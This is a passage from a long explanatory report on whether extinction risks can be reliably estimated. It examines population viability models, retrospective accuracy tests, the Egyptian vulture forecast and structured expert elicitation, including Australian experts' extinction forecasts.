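Those cases require extremely small risks. By the minimum-interval formula, a record one-fifth as long as the horizon puts the upper limit below 10% only when the estimate is below about 7 in a billion. Estimates for large populations can be extremely small, and Hakoyama's for the Japanese eel over the next century were 4 in 100 million or less. For a herd with an estimated risk of 1% or 5%, a record that short would do very little to narrow the range of plausible risks.

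### If the model is wrong

All of these intervals assume that the population follows a random walk with drift and will continue to do so. Under that assumption, they show how far the true trend and variance might be from their estimates. In *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?*, a summary for other ecologists, Hakoyama likewise qualifies the conclusion, saying it holds "at least under the drift-Wiener process", the technical name for that random walk.

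Ellner and Holmes list what this model leaves out, including demographic stochasticity, inbreeding, population catastrophes, habitat loss, climate change and newly arrived predators or diseases. They had just shown that some long forecasts can be precise, but they called projections of 25 to 100 years based on environmental stochasticity alone "problematic" in general. Coulson, Mace and colleagues argued in *The use and abuse of population viability analysis* (2001) that a PVA can be accurate only if its data are extensive and reliable and birth and death rates are stationary or change predictably. They added that population catastrophes, whose probability is hard to estimate, have probably led to many extinctions.

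The omissions matter most for the very small risks that look most precise. Suppose a population has a 7-in-a-billion chance of dying out within a century under the random walk, but each year there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disease that would kill every animal. The disease alone would create a risk of about 1% over the century, more than a million times the model's estimate. Sixty years of counts would have a 99.4% chance of containing no sign of it, and the interval around the estimate would then be as narrow as if the disease did not exist.

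Hakoyama tested some departures from the model by simulating counting errors, runs of similar years and weak effects of crowding. The estimates changed but stayed far below the level that would have altered the population's classification. The simulations did not include population catastrophes or sudden changes in conditions, which Hakoyama says need separate checks.

### Comparing options

An imprecise estimate of the trend matters less when a manager needs to know which of two actions would help more, as managers often do. Suppose the deer managers can either raise the herd's mean log growth rate by 0.02, perhaps by reducing poaching, or release 500 animals now. The table gives the probability of losing the herd within 50 years at the bottom, middle and top of the interval for the trend.

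| Action | Trend is −0.13 | Trend is −0.05 | Trend is +0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 45% | 0.24% |
| Raise the growth rate | 97.5% | 21% | 0.03% |
| Release 500 animals | 99.1% | 34% | 0.08% |

The managers cannot tell which column applies, but raising the growth rate is the better choice in all three. However, it lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the middle column and by only about two points or less in the others, so they would find it hard to judge whether the action is worth its cost.

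The order of the actions is not always so stable either. Lande's model showed that extra habitat can greatly help a growing population but barely help a shrinking one, so the better action may depend on the trend, which managers cannot measure. Before 2003, ecologists often claimed that PVA was reliable for relative risk, but the evidence came from only two case studies. *Reliability of Relative Predictions in Population Viability Analysis* (McCarthy, Andelman and Possingham, 2003) tested the claim with simulations.

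They invented 160 species by combining growth rates, habitat sizes and amounts of yearly variation. For each species they simulated a record of 10, 20, 50 or 100 years, fitted a model to it, and predicted the chance of falling to one individual within the next century. Because they had created the species, they could compare the prediction with the true risk. They used the same model as Ludwig and confirmed his result about how uncertain the absolute predictions are. For a quarter of the species, the middle 90% of predictions from 1,000 different ten-year records spanned more than 96 percentage points.

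The ranking of species was more reliable. McCarthy and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order and 0 when they are unrelated. They then tested how often the model identified the better of two actions, raising the growth rate by 5% or raising the number of animals the habitat could support by 50%. They chose these amounts so that each action was better for half of the species.

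| | 10 years of data | 100 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and true extinction risk | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Better action identified | 67–74% of the time | 92–93% of the time |

The lower figures for choosing an action come from comparing extinction risks, and the higher ones from comparing expected minimum population sizes. The expected minimum is the lowest size a population reaches in each simulation run, averaged across runs. It also ranked the species much better, with a correlation of 0.90 from ten years of data. About two-thirds of the species had a true extinction risk of roughly zero, so extinction risk gave almost no basis for ranking them, but their expected minimum sizes still differed.

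A coin toss would pick the better action half the time, so 67% is a modest improvement. The predicted benefit of an action was far more consistent than the predicted risk. With ten years of data, the middle 90% of predictions for the benefit of extra habitat spanned no more than about 11 percentage points for any species. Some of that consistency arises simply because no action can reduce a risk that is already zero.

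Ranking different species is harder than ranking actions for one species. An error in the deer herd's estimated trend affects both actions for the herd, but it does not cancel out when managers compare the herd with a population of owls, whose estimated trend has its own error. McCarthy and colleagues accept that such rankings depend partly on how precise the estimates of absolute risk are.

Their results are a best case in one respect, because they fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data, with perfect counts and no differences between individuals. They left open how well relative predictions would hold up without those advantages. But they used only one series of counts, which made the test harder than it often is in practice, where ecologists can add counts from other populations or survival rates from related species. For the mountain pygmy possum in New South Wales,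 surveys of several populations over 15 years produced almost 60 years' worth of yearly data.

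## Did the predictions come true?

McCarthy and colleagues could score their predictions because they had invented the species and knew the true risks. With a real population, ecologists only find out whether it declined. So they test a model retrospectively on many populations, checking whether about as many declined as the model predicted.

### Twenty-one populations, split in half

Brook, O'Grady and colleagues carried out the first large test of this kind in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology* (2000). They searched for long-term studies detailed enough to build a full simulation and found 21 suitable populations: 11 of mammals, eight of birds, one of reptiles and one of fish. They estimated birth rates, death rates and other inputs from the first half of each record. They then ran 500 simulations of each population in each of five programs, including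 Vortex and two versions of RAMAS, and compared the results with the second half of the record.

Only one of the 21 populations had died out, so the researchers instead tested predictions of quasi-extinction, which means falling below a chosen size. For each population, they found the size that the program gave it a 50% chance of falling below. That threshold might be 300 animals for one population and 40 for another. If the probabilities were well calibrated, about half of the populations should have fallen below their thresholds. The researchers repeated the comparison for other levels of risk.

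| Stated risk | Populations expected to fall below their thresholds | Populations that did, depending on the program |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.9 | 16 to 19 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 8 to 11 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1 to 4 |

(One program ran out of memory on the fish, so its results cover 20 populations.)

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the programs did not consistently predict too many or too few animals. The five programs also gave similar probabilities of decline, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.88. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five used the same data and a wrong death rate would have skewed every program's predictions.

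Brook and colleagues concluded that PVA was a "valid and sufficiently accurate tool for categorizing and managing endangered species". Many ecologists had doubted this, and courts had rejected conclusions based on it because its reliability was uncertain. Defenders of PVA often replied that it only needed to rank options correctly. Brook and colleagues thought this was not enough, because managers must also judge whether an action will help enough to justify its cost.

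### What the test could not detect

The test could check calibration but not discrimination, because every population had the same stated risk at each level. Forecaster A's forecasts had the same limitation, since all 100 populations were given a 20% chance of decline.

In 2002 Stephen Ellner, John Fieberg and two co-authors raised the related objection that Brook and colleagues had found no bias across the whole group, but had not shown that the estimate for any one species was accurate (summarised in Holmes, Fagan and colleagues, 2005, *Cross Validation of Quasi-extinction Risks from Real Time Series*). Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Suppose the true chance of falling below the "50%" threshold was 95% for ten populations, 5% for another ten and 50% for the last one. The expected number of declines would still be 10.5, although 20 of the 21 estimates were badly wrong.

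Ellner and his co-authors used simulated populations to show that predictions can easily match the total for a group while being wrong about its members. They generated 12 years of data for each population, forecast the next 12 years and applied the same test to groups of 21. The totals agreed well with the predictions, but the estimates for individual populations were often far from the true risk. The formula for the minimum interval also implies that individual estimates can be far off. When the horizon is as long as the record, an estimate of 50% from counts alone has an interval of 2.5% to 97.5%.

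With only 21 populations, the significance test that Brook and colleagues used could reliably detect only large errors, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out moderate bias. If populations with a stated 10% risk of decline had a true risk of 20%, the test would miss the error about three times in four. If the stated risk were 50% and the true risk 70%, it would miss the error almost half the time.

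In 2001, Coulson and colleagues objected to the choice of populations, some of which belonged to abundant, thoroughly studied species such as white-tailed deer and domestic sheep. Ecologists rarely have such good data on a threatened species, so the test probably showed population viability analysis at close to its best. In their original paper, Brook and colleagues had partly accepted both this point and the need for stable birth and death rates. They warned that their results might not apply where data were scarce, that accuracy would be questionable if those rates changed substantially, and that analysts might overlook events such as population catastrophes.

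*Critiques of PVA Ask the Wrong Questions* (Brook, Burgman and colleagues, 2002) answered the critics. According to Holmes and colleagues, it argued that PVA, despite its quantitative weaknesses, was still better than management approaches that ignore potentially valuable data. This is weaker than the claim Brook and colleagues made in 2000. PVA could be the best available method and still be too inaccurate for deciding whether a particular species is endangered. To show that it is the best, someone would also have to test the alternatives on the same populations.

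### Predicting declines in 271 records

Holmes and colleagues tested a simpler model, the random walk, on many more populations. They collected 222 records of Pacific salmon and 49 of other animals, including grizzly bears, lions and whooping cranes. Most of the species were or had been of conservation concern. They cut the records into stretches of 21 years, or 26 for salmon, and took no more than ten stretches from any record. They fitted the model to the early part of each stretch and forecast the last ten years. Brook and colleagues had pooled forecasts ranging from six to 28 years, which made their results harder to interpret.

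The researchers estimated the variance both directly from the counts and with Holmes's running-sum method, which tries to remove the effect of miscounts. For the other animals, whose counts were fairly accurate, both methods predicted the frequency of small and large declines well. For salmon, the direct method predicted too few small declines and too many large ones. The running-sum method came closer, although it slightly underestimated the risk of declines of every size. For the salmon populations with the longest records, the bias did not grow when the researchers extended the horizon to 20 and then 30 years.

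Across the data set, 9% of the ten-year periods included a population decline of at least 95%, as the running-sum method had predicted. An agency that looks after many populations can use such a figure even if the estimates for individual populations are poor. Holmes and colleagues give the example of ten populations with an average risk of severe decline of 20%. The agency should expect about two of them to decline severely, without knowing which. If their fates are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

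The model was much less useful for identifying the populations in danger. For periods in which a population did fall by at least 95%, the running-sum method had predicted an average risk of 9%, the same as for the whole set. Holmes and colleagues suggest that most of these populations were at low risk but unlucky. When most populations are at low risk, many of the declines will happen among them because they are so numerous.

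This explanation is sound, but it does not fully account for the result. Suppose that 100 populations each have a 45% risk of a severe decline and 900 each have a 5% risk. On average, 45 populations from each group will decline. That is 9% of all the populations, and half of those that decline will be low-risk populations that had bad luck. A forecaster who knew every true risk would still have given the declining populations an average risk of 25%, far above the overall average of 9%.

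If the two averages are equal, then either nearly all the populations had the same true risk or the estimates did not track the differences between them. Holmes and colleagues point out that their data cannot show which, because nobody knows the true risks. Nearly equal risks would be surprising, though, because salmon were more likely to suffer large declines than the other animals, and among the salmon, 62 populations were declining while 143 fluctuated without a strong trend. Some of that contrast comes from hindsight, since the researchers used the whole record to classify each population. Even so, the result probably arose at least partly because the estimates tracked differences in risk poorly. In McCarthy and colleagues' simulations, estimates from ten years of data did rank species better than chance, but under more favourable conditions.

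### Seven actual extinctions

Seven of the 271 populations died out while biologists were counting them. The table shows the probability each method gave, based on counts from earlier years, that a population would fall to one individual within the ten-year period in which it died out.

| Population | Direct method | Running-sum method |
|---|---|---|
| Snake River sockeye salmon | 33% | 9.5% |
| African wild dog | 10.3% | 0% |
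| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 0.2% | 0% |
| Middle spotted woodpecker | 0% | 0% |
| Golden plover | 0% | 0% |
| Wood turtle, first population | 0% | 0% |
| Wood turtle, second population | 0% | 0% |

Both methods gave an estimated risk of zero or nearly zero for five of the seven. The running-sum method, which had predicted salmon declines better, estimated zero risk for six. Its lower variance estimate makes a sudden collapse seem less likely.

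Bad luck is a poor explanation for these failures. If several populations with an estimated risk of zero die out, the model is missing something. Here it seems to have missed the possibility of unusually large drops. All seven populations had been declining or at least not growing, but six of them ended with a drop in their counts far outside the range of earlier years. Only the sockeye salmon died out after a drop no larger than earlier ones.

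Holmes and colleagues interpret the six drops as population catastrophes, meaning sudden, unpredictable events. The drops could also partly reflect how populations die out. If a population's last five animals all die in one year, the proportional decline is extreme, but the cause may be only demographic stochasticity (chance variation in individual births and deaths), which the random-walk model leaves out. Under either explanation, a longer record of ordinary years would have made the estimates more precise but not much more accurate.

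These seven cases do not show how often extinctions happen, because Holmes and colleagues accepted shorter records for populations that had died out. They also note that biologists may be more likely to document an extinction than an uneventful decade.

Laboratory populations can supply more extinctions. Ferguson and Ponciano's *Predicting the process of extinction in experimental microcosms* (2013) reanalysed an experiment that kept water fleas in small tanks for nearly two years, long enough for roughly 15 to 70 generations. In three tanks the water fleas were the only animals grazing on the algae, and one population died out. In three others they shared the tank with two other grazing species, and all three water flea populations died out.

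Ferguson and Ponciano fitted many versions of a population model to the counts and compared how long the simulated and real populations took to fall to each size. The predictions improved when the model let chance variation in one period affect the next, as it tends to when species interact. Ecologists may therefore be able to account for a competitor's effects even if they have counted only one species. This was easier than forecasting, though, because the researchers had estimated the models' inputs from the same populations.

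### Plants in a changed environment

Brook and colleagues had no plants in their sample. Crone, Ellis and colleagues (2013) studied 82 populations of 20 plant species in *Ability of Matrix Models to Explain the Past and Predict the Future*. They used models that divide a population into life stages, such as seedlings and flowering adults, and estimate how likely a plant is to survive, grow or reproduce at each stage. Botanists returned to the sites at least five years after the original studies and recounted the plants.

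If the models' 95% limits had been right, about 78 of the 82 populations would have been within them. Only about 33 (40%) were. The published data set, *Demographic modeling results for plant populations*, calls the models "not very good at predicting future population dynamics" but still useful for describing the years of the original studies.

Crone and colleagues found that forecast errors were associated with how much the environment differed between the original study and the forecast period, but not with the effects of crowding. *How do plant ecologists use matrix population models?* reports that most such studies have fewer than five year-to-year sets of survival and growth rates. However, Crone and colleagues found that populations with more years of data or more plants did not have better forecasts.

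This directly supports Coulson and colleagues' concern about stationarity. Crone and colleagues suggest that modeling the changing environment itself might work better. Since this is often not feasible, they think managers may be wiser to make cautious decisions than to expect precise forecasts.

This result and the more favourable one for animals could both be right. Crone and colleagues checked whether each plant population was within the limits forecast for it. Brook and colleagues checked totals across populations, where individual errors can cancel, so forecasts that failed the first test could still pass this one.

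Changing conditions affect a comparison between places less when those places go through the same changes. *The predictive accuracy of population viability analysis* (2003) reports a test on two small Australian mammals, the bush rat and the agile antechinus, in patches of habitat. The predictions did not closely match the survey, but the animals generally occupied the patches where the model predicted they were likely to be. The researchers concluded that population viability analysis is better at predicting relative outcomes than absolute ones.

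### The vultures that did not die out

Some forecasts fail because people remove the danger. In 2009 Carrete and colleagues published a population viability analysis for the Egyptian vulture in Spain, a long-lived bird that sometimes collides with wind turbines. In *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?* (2025), Ferrer, García-Macía and colleagues compared its predictions with later counts. They report that it predicted the vultures would disappear from Andalusia, in the south, by 2018 and from the whole Iberian Peninsula by 2021. Instead, the Iberian population grew 5.4%, from 1,529 breeding pairs in 2008 to 1,612 in 2021. (Ferrer and colleagues give 2.6%, which does not fit their own counts.) The Andalusian population fell from 33 pairs to 28.

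The 2009 model used data from 2004 to 2008. Ferrer and colleagues show how three of its inputs changed in Andalusia.

| | 2004–2008 | 2009–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average young per pair each year | 0.633 | 0.947 |
| Vultures killed each year at the wind farms studied | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Adults killed by poison each year | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Protective action may explain some of these changes. In 2004, Andalusia adopted a strategy against the poisoned baits that people put out for predators, and detected cases of poisoning fell from 205 in 2006 to 21 in 2019. Since 2008, the wind farms have had to employ observers who watch for large birds. The observers phone the control room, which stops the dangerous turbine within three minutes. Since 2017, Ferrer and colleagues have fed selected pairs to help them raise more young.

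The evidence is stronger for some measures than for others. Fewer poisonings must have helped, though not as much as Ferrer and colleagues suggest. They report average poison mortality of 0.2% for 2004 to 2022 and call this 9.5 times lower than the figure in the 2009 model. That average cannot be right, because it is lower than the rate in either of the two periods it covers. Weighted by years, it should be about 1.2%, which is 1.6 times lower than the model's figure.

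The evidence on turbines is weaker. The averages correspond to about four deaths in the first five years and seven in the next fourteen. Even if the danger had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. However, Ferrer and colleagues report that stopping turbines reduced deaths of another species, the griffon vulture, by 93%. The feeding cannot explain any rise in the number of young before 2017.

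The measures also explain little about Spain as a whole. Ferrer and colleagues describe measures only in Andalusia, which had just 2% or so of the breeding pairs and where the population shrank. Spain's wind power capacity grew by more than half between 2009 and 2022, and as far as Ferrer and colleagues know, no turbine was removed to protect Egyptian vultures. If turbines had been as dangerous as assumed in the model, the national population should have suffered.

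Poor inputs are therefore a better explanation for the national forecast. Carrete and colleagues had records of only a handful of deaths over a few years. Two of the dead birds held breeding territories, which were about 6 and 15 kilometres away, so the researchers assumed that every pair in Spain within 15 kilometres of a wind farm faced the same danger. They applied a death rate from a few Andalusian sites to 389 pairs. Ferrer and colleagues argue that a small number of badly placed turbines cause most collisions, and that distance from a nest is a poor guide to the danger.

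Even these faults seem too small to explain the forecast as Ferrer and colleagues describe it. For 33 pairs to fall to one within ten years, the population must shrink by about 30% a year. When they repeated the simulation with average breeding and death rates for 2004 to 2022, the Andalusian population grew by 2.3% a year. The original rates would lower that growth by at most about 14 percentage points, even if every additional chick survived to breed. The full drop would still leave about nine pairs after ten years. Either the 2009 model contained some other very pessimistic assumption, or Ferrer and colleagues overstate how soon it predicted extinction.

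Their own simulation also did poorly. It gave no chance of extinction within 50 years and projected growth of 2.3% a year, which would have produced about 44 pairs by 2021, but observers counted 28. The model got the direction of change wrong even though its inputs came largely from the years it was supposed to reproduce.

Ferrer and colleagues have a stake in showing that these measures work and that the earlier warning was exaggerated. They took part in the feeding, and their affiliations include the Migres Foundation, which designed the protocol for recording collisions at the wind farms. The national counts are enough to show that the vultures did not disappear, but the explanation for their survival deserves more caution.

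### How to score a forecast that people acted on

Conservation biologists publish warnings partly so that someone will prevent the extinctions they predict. If managers succeed, an accurate forecast can look wrong.

Suppose that, without help, 50 populations each have a 60% risk of collapse and another 50 each have a 10% risk, and that a forecaster estimates these risks correctly. Managers then protect only the first group and reduce its risk to 15%. On average, seven or eight populations in that group collapse, compared with five in the other. Someone who compared the forecasts with these outcomes would wrongly conclude that the 60% was four times too high and that the forecaster could barely tell which populations were in danger, because the forecasts were for populations without help.

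Leaving the protected populations out of the test would not solve the problem. Managers tend to protect the populations that seem most at risk, so most of those left would have low forecasts of extinction risk. The test would then provide little evidence about whether high forecasts are accurate, which is what managers most need to know.

Forecasters can also excuse any false alarm by saying that people prevented the predicted outcome. To support that claim, ecologists need evidence that people reduced the specific danger in the forecast by enough to change the outcome. They can compare the population with similar ones that received no help. They can also rerun the original model with the death rates observed after the forecast. If the results then match the population counts, the changed death rates probably explain why the forecast failed, although ecologists must still show that protection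 changed those rates. If the results still don't match, as with the Andalusian vultures, the model probably has other faults.

Forecasters can make this easier by publishing conditional forecasts. Robinson and colleagues, for example, gave the vaquita a separate extinction probability for each of three possible reductions in drownings. Once observers know how far drownings fell, they can score only the matching forecast against the outcome. To measure calibration, ecologists would still need to pool such forecasts for many species.

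## How does expert judgement compare with models?

In 2002, Brook and colleagues defended population viability analysis as better than the alternatives, but nobody had tested the alternatives on the same populations. The main alternative is to ask experts, which is the only option for many threatened species because ecologists lack the data to fit a model. People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe also lack such data, so they too have to rely on expert judgement.

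### A contest with known answers

McCarthy, Keith and colleagues (2004) ran a contest between the two methods in *Comparing predictions of extinction risk using models and subjective judgement*. They invented nine species, including a frog, an owl and a salmon, and wrote a detailed simulation of each. The simulations generated the true risks and ten years of imperfect survey data. Entrants saw the survey data but not the true risks. They could also question a "Sensible Biologist", the person who had written the simulations, who answered only what a field biologist would probably know.

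For each species, entrants predicted the risks of extinction and of falling to half and to a quarter of the starting population size, over 10 and 50 years. They also estimated the size that the population had a 50% chance of falling to. They repeated these predictions for two scenarios, one with 20% fewer young and one with habitat that could support 20% more individuals.

The main results come from four species without habitat maps. For these, nine entrants used models and ten used judgement. Some of the ten read the material and chose numbers that seemed right. Others scored features such as population size and trend, and turned the total into a probability.

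| Average error | Models | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, both horizons | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Risk over 10 years | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Risk over 50 years | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Change in risk when conditions change | 0.14 | 0.15 |

An error of 0.23 is roughly 23 percentage points. If the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, always answering 50% would give an average error of 25 points, so neither method did impressively. The models' small lead could easily be luck. Both methods predicted changes in risk better than risk itself, although changes also tend to be smaller, which leaves less room for error.

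The clearer difference was in bias. Judgement overestimated the four species' risks by an average of about 0.20, compared with about 0.04 for models. The five least biased entrants all used models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. However, the models' average was low partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, ranging from an overestimate of 0.23 for the snail to an underestimate of 0.15 for a small plant. People who are unsure also tend to choose middling numbers, which are too high when the true risk is low, so judgement might look less pessimistic, or even optimistic, for species at higher risk.

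Models and expert judgement both underestimated the effect of the changed conditions on the small plant, models by 0.26 on average and judgement by 0.34. When the plant produced fewer seeds, inbreeding increased its extinction risk far more than entrants expected. Using a model does not prevent this kind of error if the modeller leaves out the process that matters.

The comparison favoured models more than the table suggests, because McCarthy and colleagues excluded three of the 12 model entries and analysed them separately. Two used versions of the random-walk formula, which the organisers had expected to do badly on these species. The third came from an inexperienced modeller whose risk estimates seemed unreasonably high. All three did poorly on absolute risk. If their average error was 0.39, including them would have erased the models' lead. Excluding the random-walk entries matters in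 practice, because that formula is often the only model ecologists have enough data to use.

The contest's invented species also faced almost no unforeseen events, such as a new disease, which McCarthy and colleagues say might outweigh any difference between the methods. The entrants who used judgement could not draw on years of fieldwork with the species, and they usually took one or two hours, compared with one or two days for the modellers. McCarthy and colleagues still preferred models, partly because other people can inspect and correct a model's assumptions.

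### The IDEA procedure

Structured expert elicitation is meant to give judgement some of that openness. Ecologists often use a version called the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds who can understand the questions.

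1. Investigate: each person studies the questions and answers them privately.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone the answers under code names and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The aim is to share evidence and find misunderstandings, not to reach agreement.
3. Estimate: each person privately answers again.
4. Aggregate: an analyst averages the second answers.

For quantities, such as next year's number of deer, each question has four parts. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked for them in this order:

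- the lowest realistic value
- the highest realistic value
- the most likely value
- the person's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Experts give their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. When estimating the probability of a single event, they skip the fourth part, rating their confidence, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

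People choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their intervals to a common level, often 80%. If L, B and U are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, the new interval runs from B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C. Suppose an ecologist's best guess is 900 deer, and she is 60% confident that the number is between 600 and 1,300. The 80% interval runs from 500 to about 1,430. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves than when they are asked for an interval at a fixed level, such as 80%.

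Researchers have used the procedure well outside ecology, including in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which covers AI.

### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole procedure on questions they could soon check. They asked 76 people to predict conditions on the reef over the following months, such as water temperature, the catch of coral trout and the density of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. The researchers could score 13 of the 14 questions.

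| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual's error score | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Typical group's error score | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Groups' 80% intervals that contained the truth | 69% | 77% |

A perfect score was 0, and the worst possible score on a question was about 0.3. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Averaging improved accuracy even before anyone had talked, and the second round improved it a little more.

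The study can't show that discussion caused the second improvement, because it had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing other people's answers. People may improve just by being asked to think again.

Some of the improvement came from correcting gross mistakes. In one group, the average estimate for starfish fell from 10.16 to 0.32 per two-minute survey after discussion, and the actual count was 0.14. All but one of the group had started at 0.5 or below, so a median, which ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, would have been 0.5 or less from the start. But discussion also gave the group a chance to find out whether the person with the outlying estimate had made a slip or knew something the others didn't.

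Averaging the estimates of all 58 people gave no better results than averaging those of a typical group of five to nine. We would expect this if people share some of their errors, because averaging reduces individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose each person's estimate has an individual error of typically 20 points and an error of 10 points that everyone shares. The typical error for one person is then √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points. For the average of seven people it is √(20²/7 + 10²), or about 13 points, and for the average of 58 it is about 10.

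Participants' comments suggest one source of shared error. Some seem to have drawn a straight line through the past data they were given and kept their estimates close to it. In effect, they assumed that the processes behind the data would not change (stationarity), as most population models do. Hemming and colleagues say this raises doubts about judgement when future conditions differ greatly from past ones.

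### Who judges well?

If some people reliably judge better than others, an organiser could ask only the best. In six workshops with 123 experts in fields including ecology, medicine and biosecurity, Burgman and colleagues tested the usual ways of identifying the best judges. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field.

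Workshop participants largely agreed on who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was between 0.68 and 0.94, even though some had met only through one-minute introductions. Participants mostly respected people with long experience, but the most respected people were not reliably the most accurate. In the second round, the correlation between respect and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across workshops and was not statistically significant in any of them.

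Respected experts may still be slightly better judges. Each correlation is based on only 13 to 25 people, and five of the six were positive, with an average of about 0.2. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to justify relying on one eminent person.

Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. Burgman and colleagues also report that group averages did about as well as the most respected member, or better. That comparison gives the groups an advantage, because it uses their answers from after the discussion but the respected member's answers from before it.

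The reef study also found no useful relationship between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated knowledge. Colleagues had not recommended any of its most accurate participants. Women's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, although the women's intervals were slightly wider. The researchers compared participants on many characteristics, so one difference could have appeared by chance, but they note that other studies have also found men more overconfident. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used IDEA to predict whether social-science findings would hold up, cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

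Slow feedback may explain why experience helps so little. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters improve with experience because they learn the next day whether they were right. An ecologist who predicts that a bird will die out within 20 years may wait most of a career to find out.

### Forecasting Australia's extinctions

Australian researchers have used expert judgement to predict extinctions. In *Quantifying extinction risk* (2018), Geyle, Woinarski and colleagues asked two panels of 13 experts about 40 birds and 41 mammals, counting subspecies separately. Each expert estimated the probability that an animal would be extinct in the wild within 20 years under current management, and stated how confident they were. Some changed their estimates after seeing the results and discussing them by email.

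The researchers used a statistical model to combine the answers, giving less weight to uncertain estimates and adjusting for experts who consistently gave higher or lower numbers than the rest. This adjustment can correct for one unusually pessimistic expert, but not for a panel that is too pessimistic overall.

Birds had the highest risks. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Birds Red Hot List* gives the King Island brown thornbill a 94% chance of extinction, the orange-bellied parrot 87% and the King Island scrubtit 83%. Nine birds but only one mammal, the central rock-rat, had a risk above 50%. Geyle and colleagues suggest that recent successes in protecting mammals from predators reassured the mammal experts.

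Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of extinctions. The table compares the totals for 2038 with those from two other methods. One applies the extinction probabilities in the definitions of the Red List, the international list of threatened species. The other assumes that animals will keep moving towards extinction at the recent rate.

| Method | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | 10 | 7 |
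| Red List probabilities | 27 | 15 |
| Recent rate continues | 3 | 4 |

Geyle and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the experts' totals lie between the other estimates. But the estimates for birds span such a wide range that almost any plausible total would fall within it. Australia has lost 29 kinds of bird in about 200 years, or roughly three every 20 years, so the experts expected the rate of bird extinctions to more than triple. Geyle and colleagues think an increase is reasonable because many threats are intensifying and climate change is adding to them.

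They also compared the experts' ranking with two rule-based systems. One was a stricter version of the Red List's highest category, called Extinction Imminent. Whether an animal qualified was not significantly related to the experts' estimates. The other was a points system from the conservation organisation NatureServe, which agreed only loosely with the experts, with a correlation of magnitude 0.5. The agreement might have been better across all threatened birds, because the researchers had used these two systems to choose most of the birds on the experts' list, which left out those that both systems rated as safer.

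Some cases favour the experts, although disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right. Both systems can give a high rank to any animal with a tiny range. The Lord Howe Island pied currawong has a tiny range, but it is locally common and its numbers are stable, and the experts rated its extinction risk as low.

In the 2004 contest, models had their clearest lead over expert judgement in forecasts over 10 years, and the two methods were almost equal over 50. Geyle and colleagues also cite the contest to defend expert judgement, but they describe the opposite pattern, saying it was comparable to models "particularly" over short periods such as 20 years.

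Researchers have since applied similar methods to other animals. Geyle, Tingley and colleagues (2020), in *Reptiles on the brink*, assessed 60 snakes and lizards and concluded that up to 11 could go extinct by 2040. Geyle, Hoskin and colleagues (2021), in *Red hot frogs*, asked 28 people about 26 frogs. Four of the frogs are probably extinct already, and the estimates for the other 22 add up to 6.7 extinctions by 2040.

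The frog study also compared people who said they had direct experience of a species, or of similar species or threats, with people who said they had little or none. Across all 26 frogs, the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. The experienced people tended to give higher risks for frogs that few participants knew well and lower risks for better-known frogs. Until the frogs' fates are known, nobody can tell whether the experienced people understood dangers that others overlooked or were attached to the animals they study.

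After a group discussion, every participant changed some estimates, and the combined risk fell for 18 of the 26 frogs, including a 34% fall for the white-bellied frog. The two groups' averages moved closer together for 16 frogs, which the researchers interpret as greater consensus. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least 16 out of 26 about one time in six. Even clear convergence would not show that the new estimates were more accurate.

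### Have the forecasts come true?

No one appears to have published a scored comparison of these forecasts with what has happened since. The closest follow-up is another round of judgement, *Australia's most imperilled vertebrates* (Garnett, Hayward-Brown and colleagues, 2022). A panel of 14 reassessed 47 highly threatened animals and gave nine of them a greater than 50% chance of extinction by 2041. The panel also judged that another 16, which Australian law still treats as living, were more likely than not already extinct. This isn't an independent test, because several of the same researchers organised both rounds.

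We can roughly test the experts' bird probabilities before 2038. If they are right and the danger is the same every year, five or six of the 40 birds should have died out by the end of 2026. By 2038, the number should be between about 6 and 14 if the birds' fates are independent. A drought that hit several species at once would widen that range.

The 16 animals that are probably extinct show how hard such a count would be, because a species can go unseen for years before anyone is willing to declare it extinct. Scorers must also decide which events count. In November 2026, The Point's *The extinction of the Leadbeater's possum, Victoria's faunal emblem* reported that the lowland Leadbeater's possum was extinct in the wild after the last animals had gone into captivity. These possums were a genetically distinct population, not the whole species, so the event would confirm some forecasts and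 be irrelevant to others.

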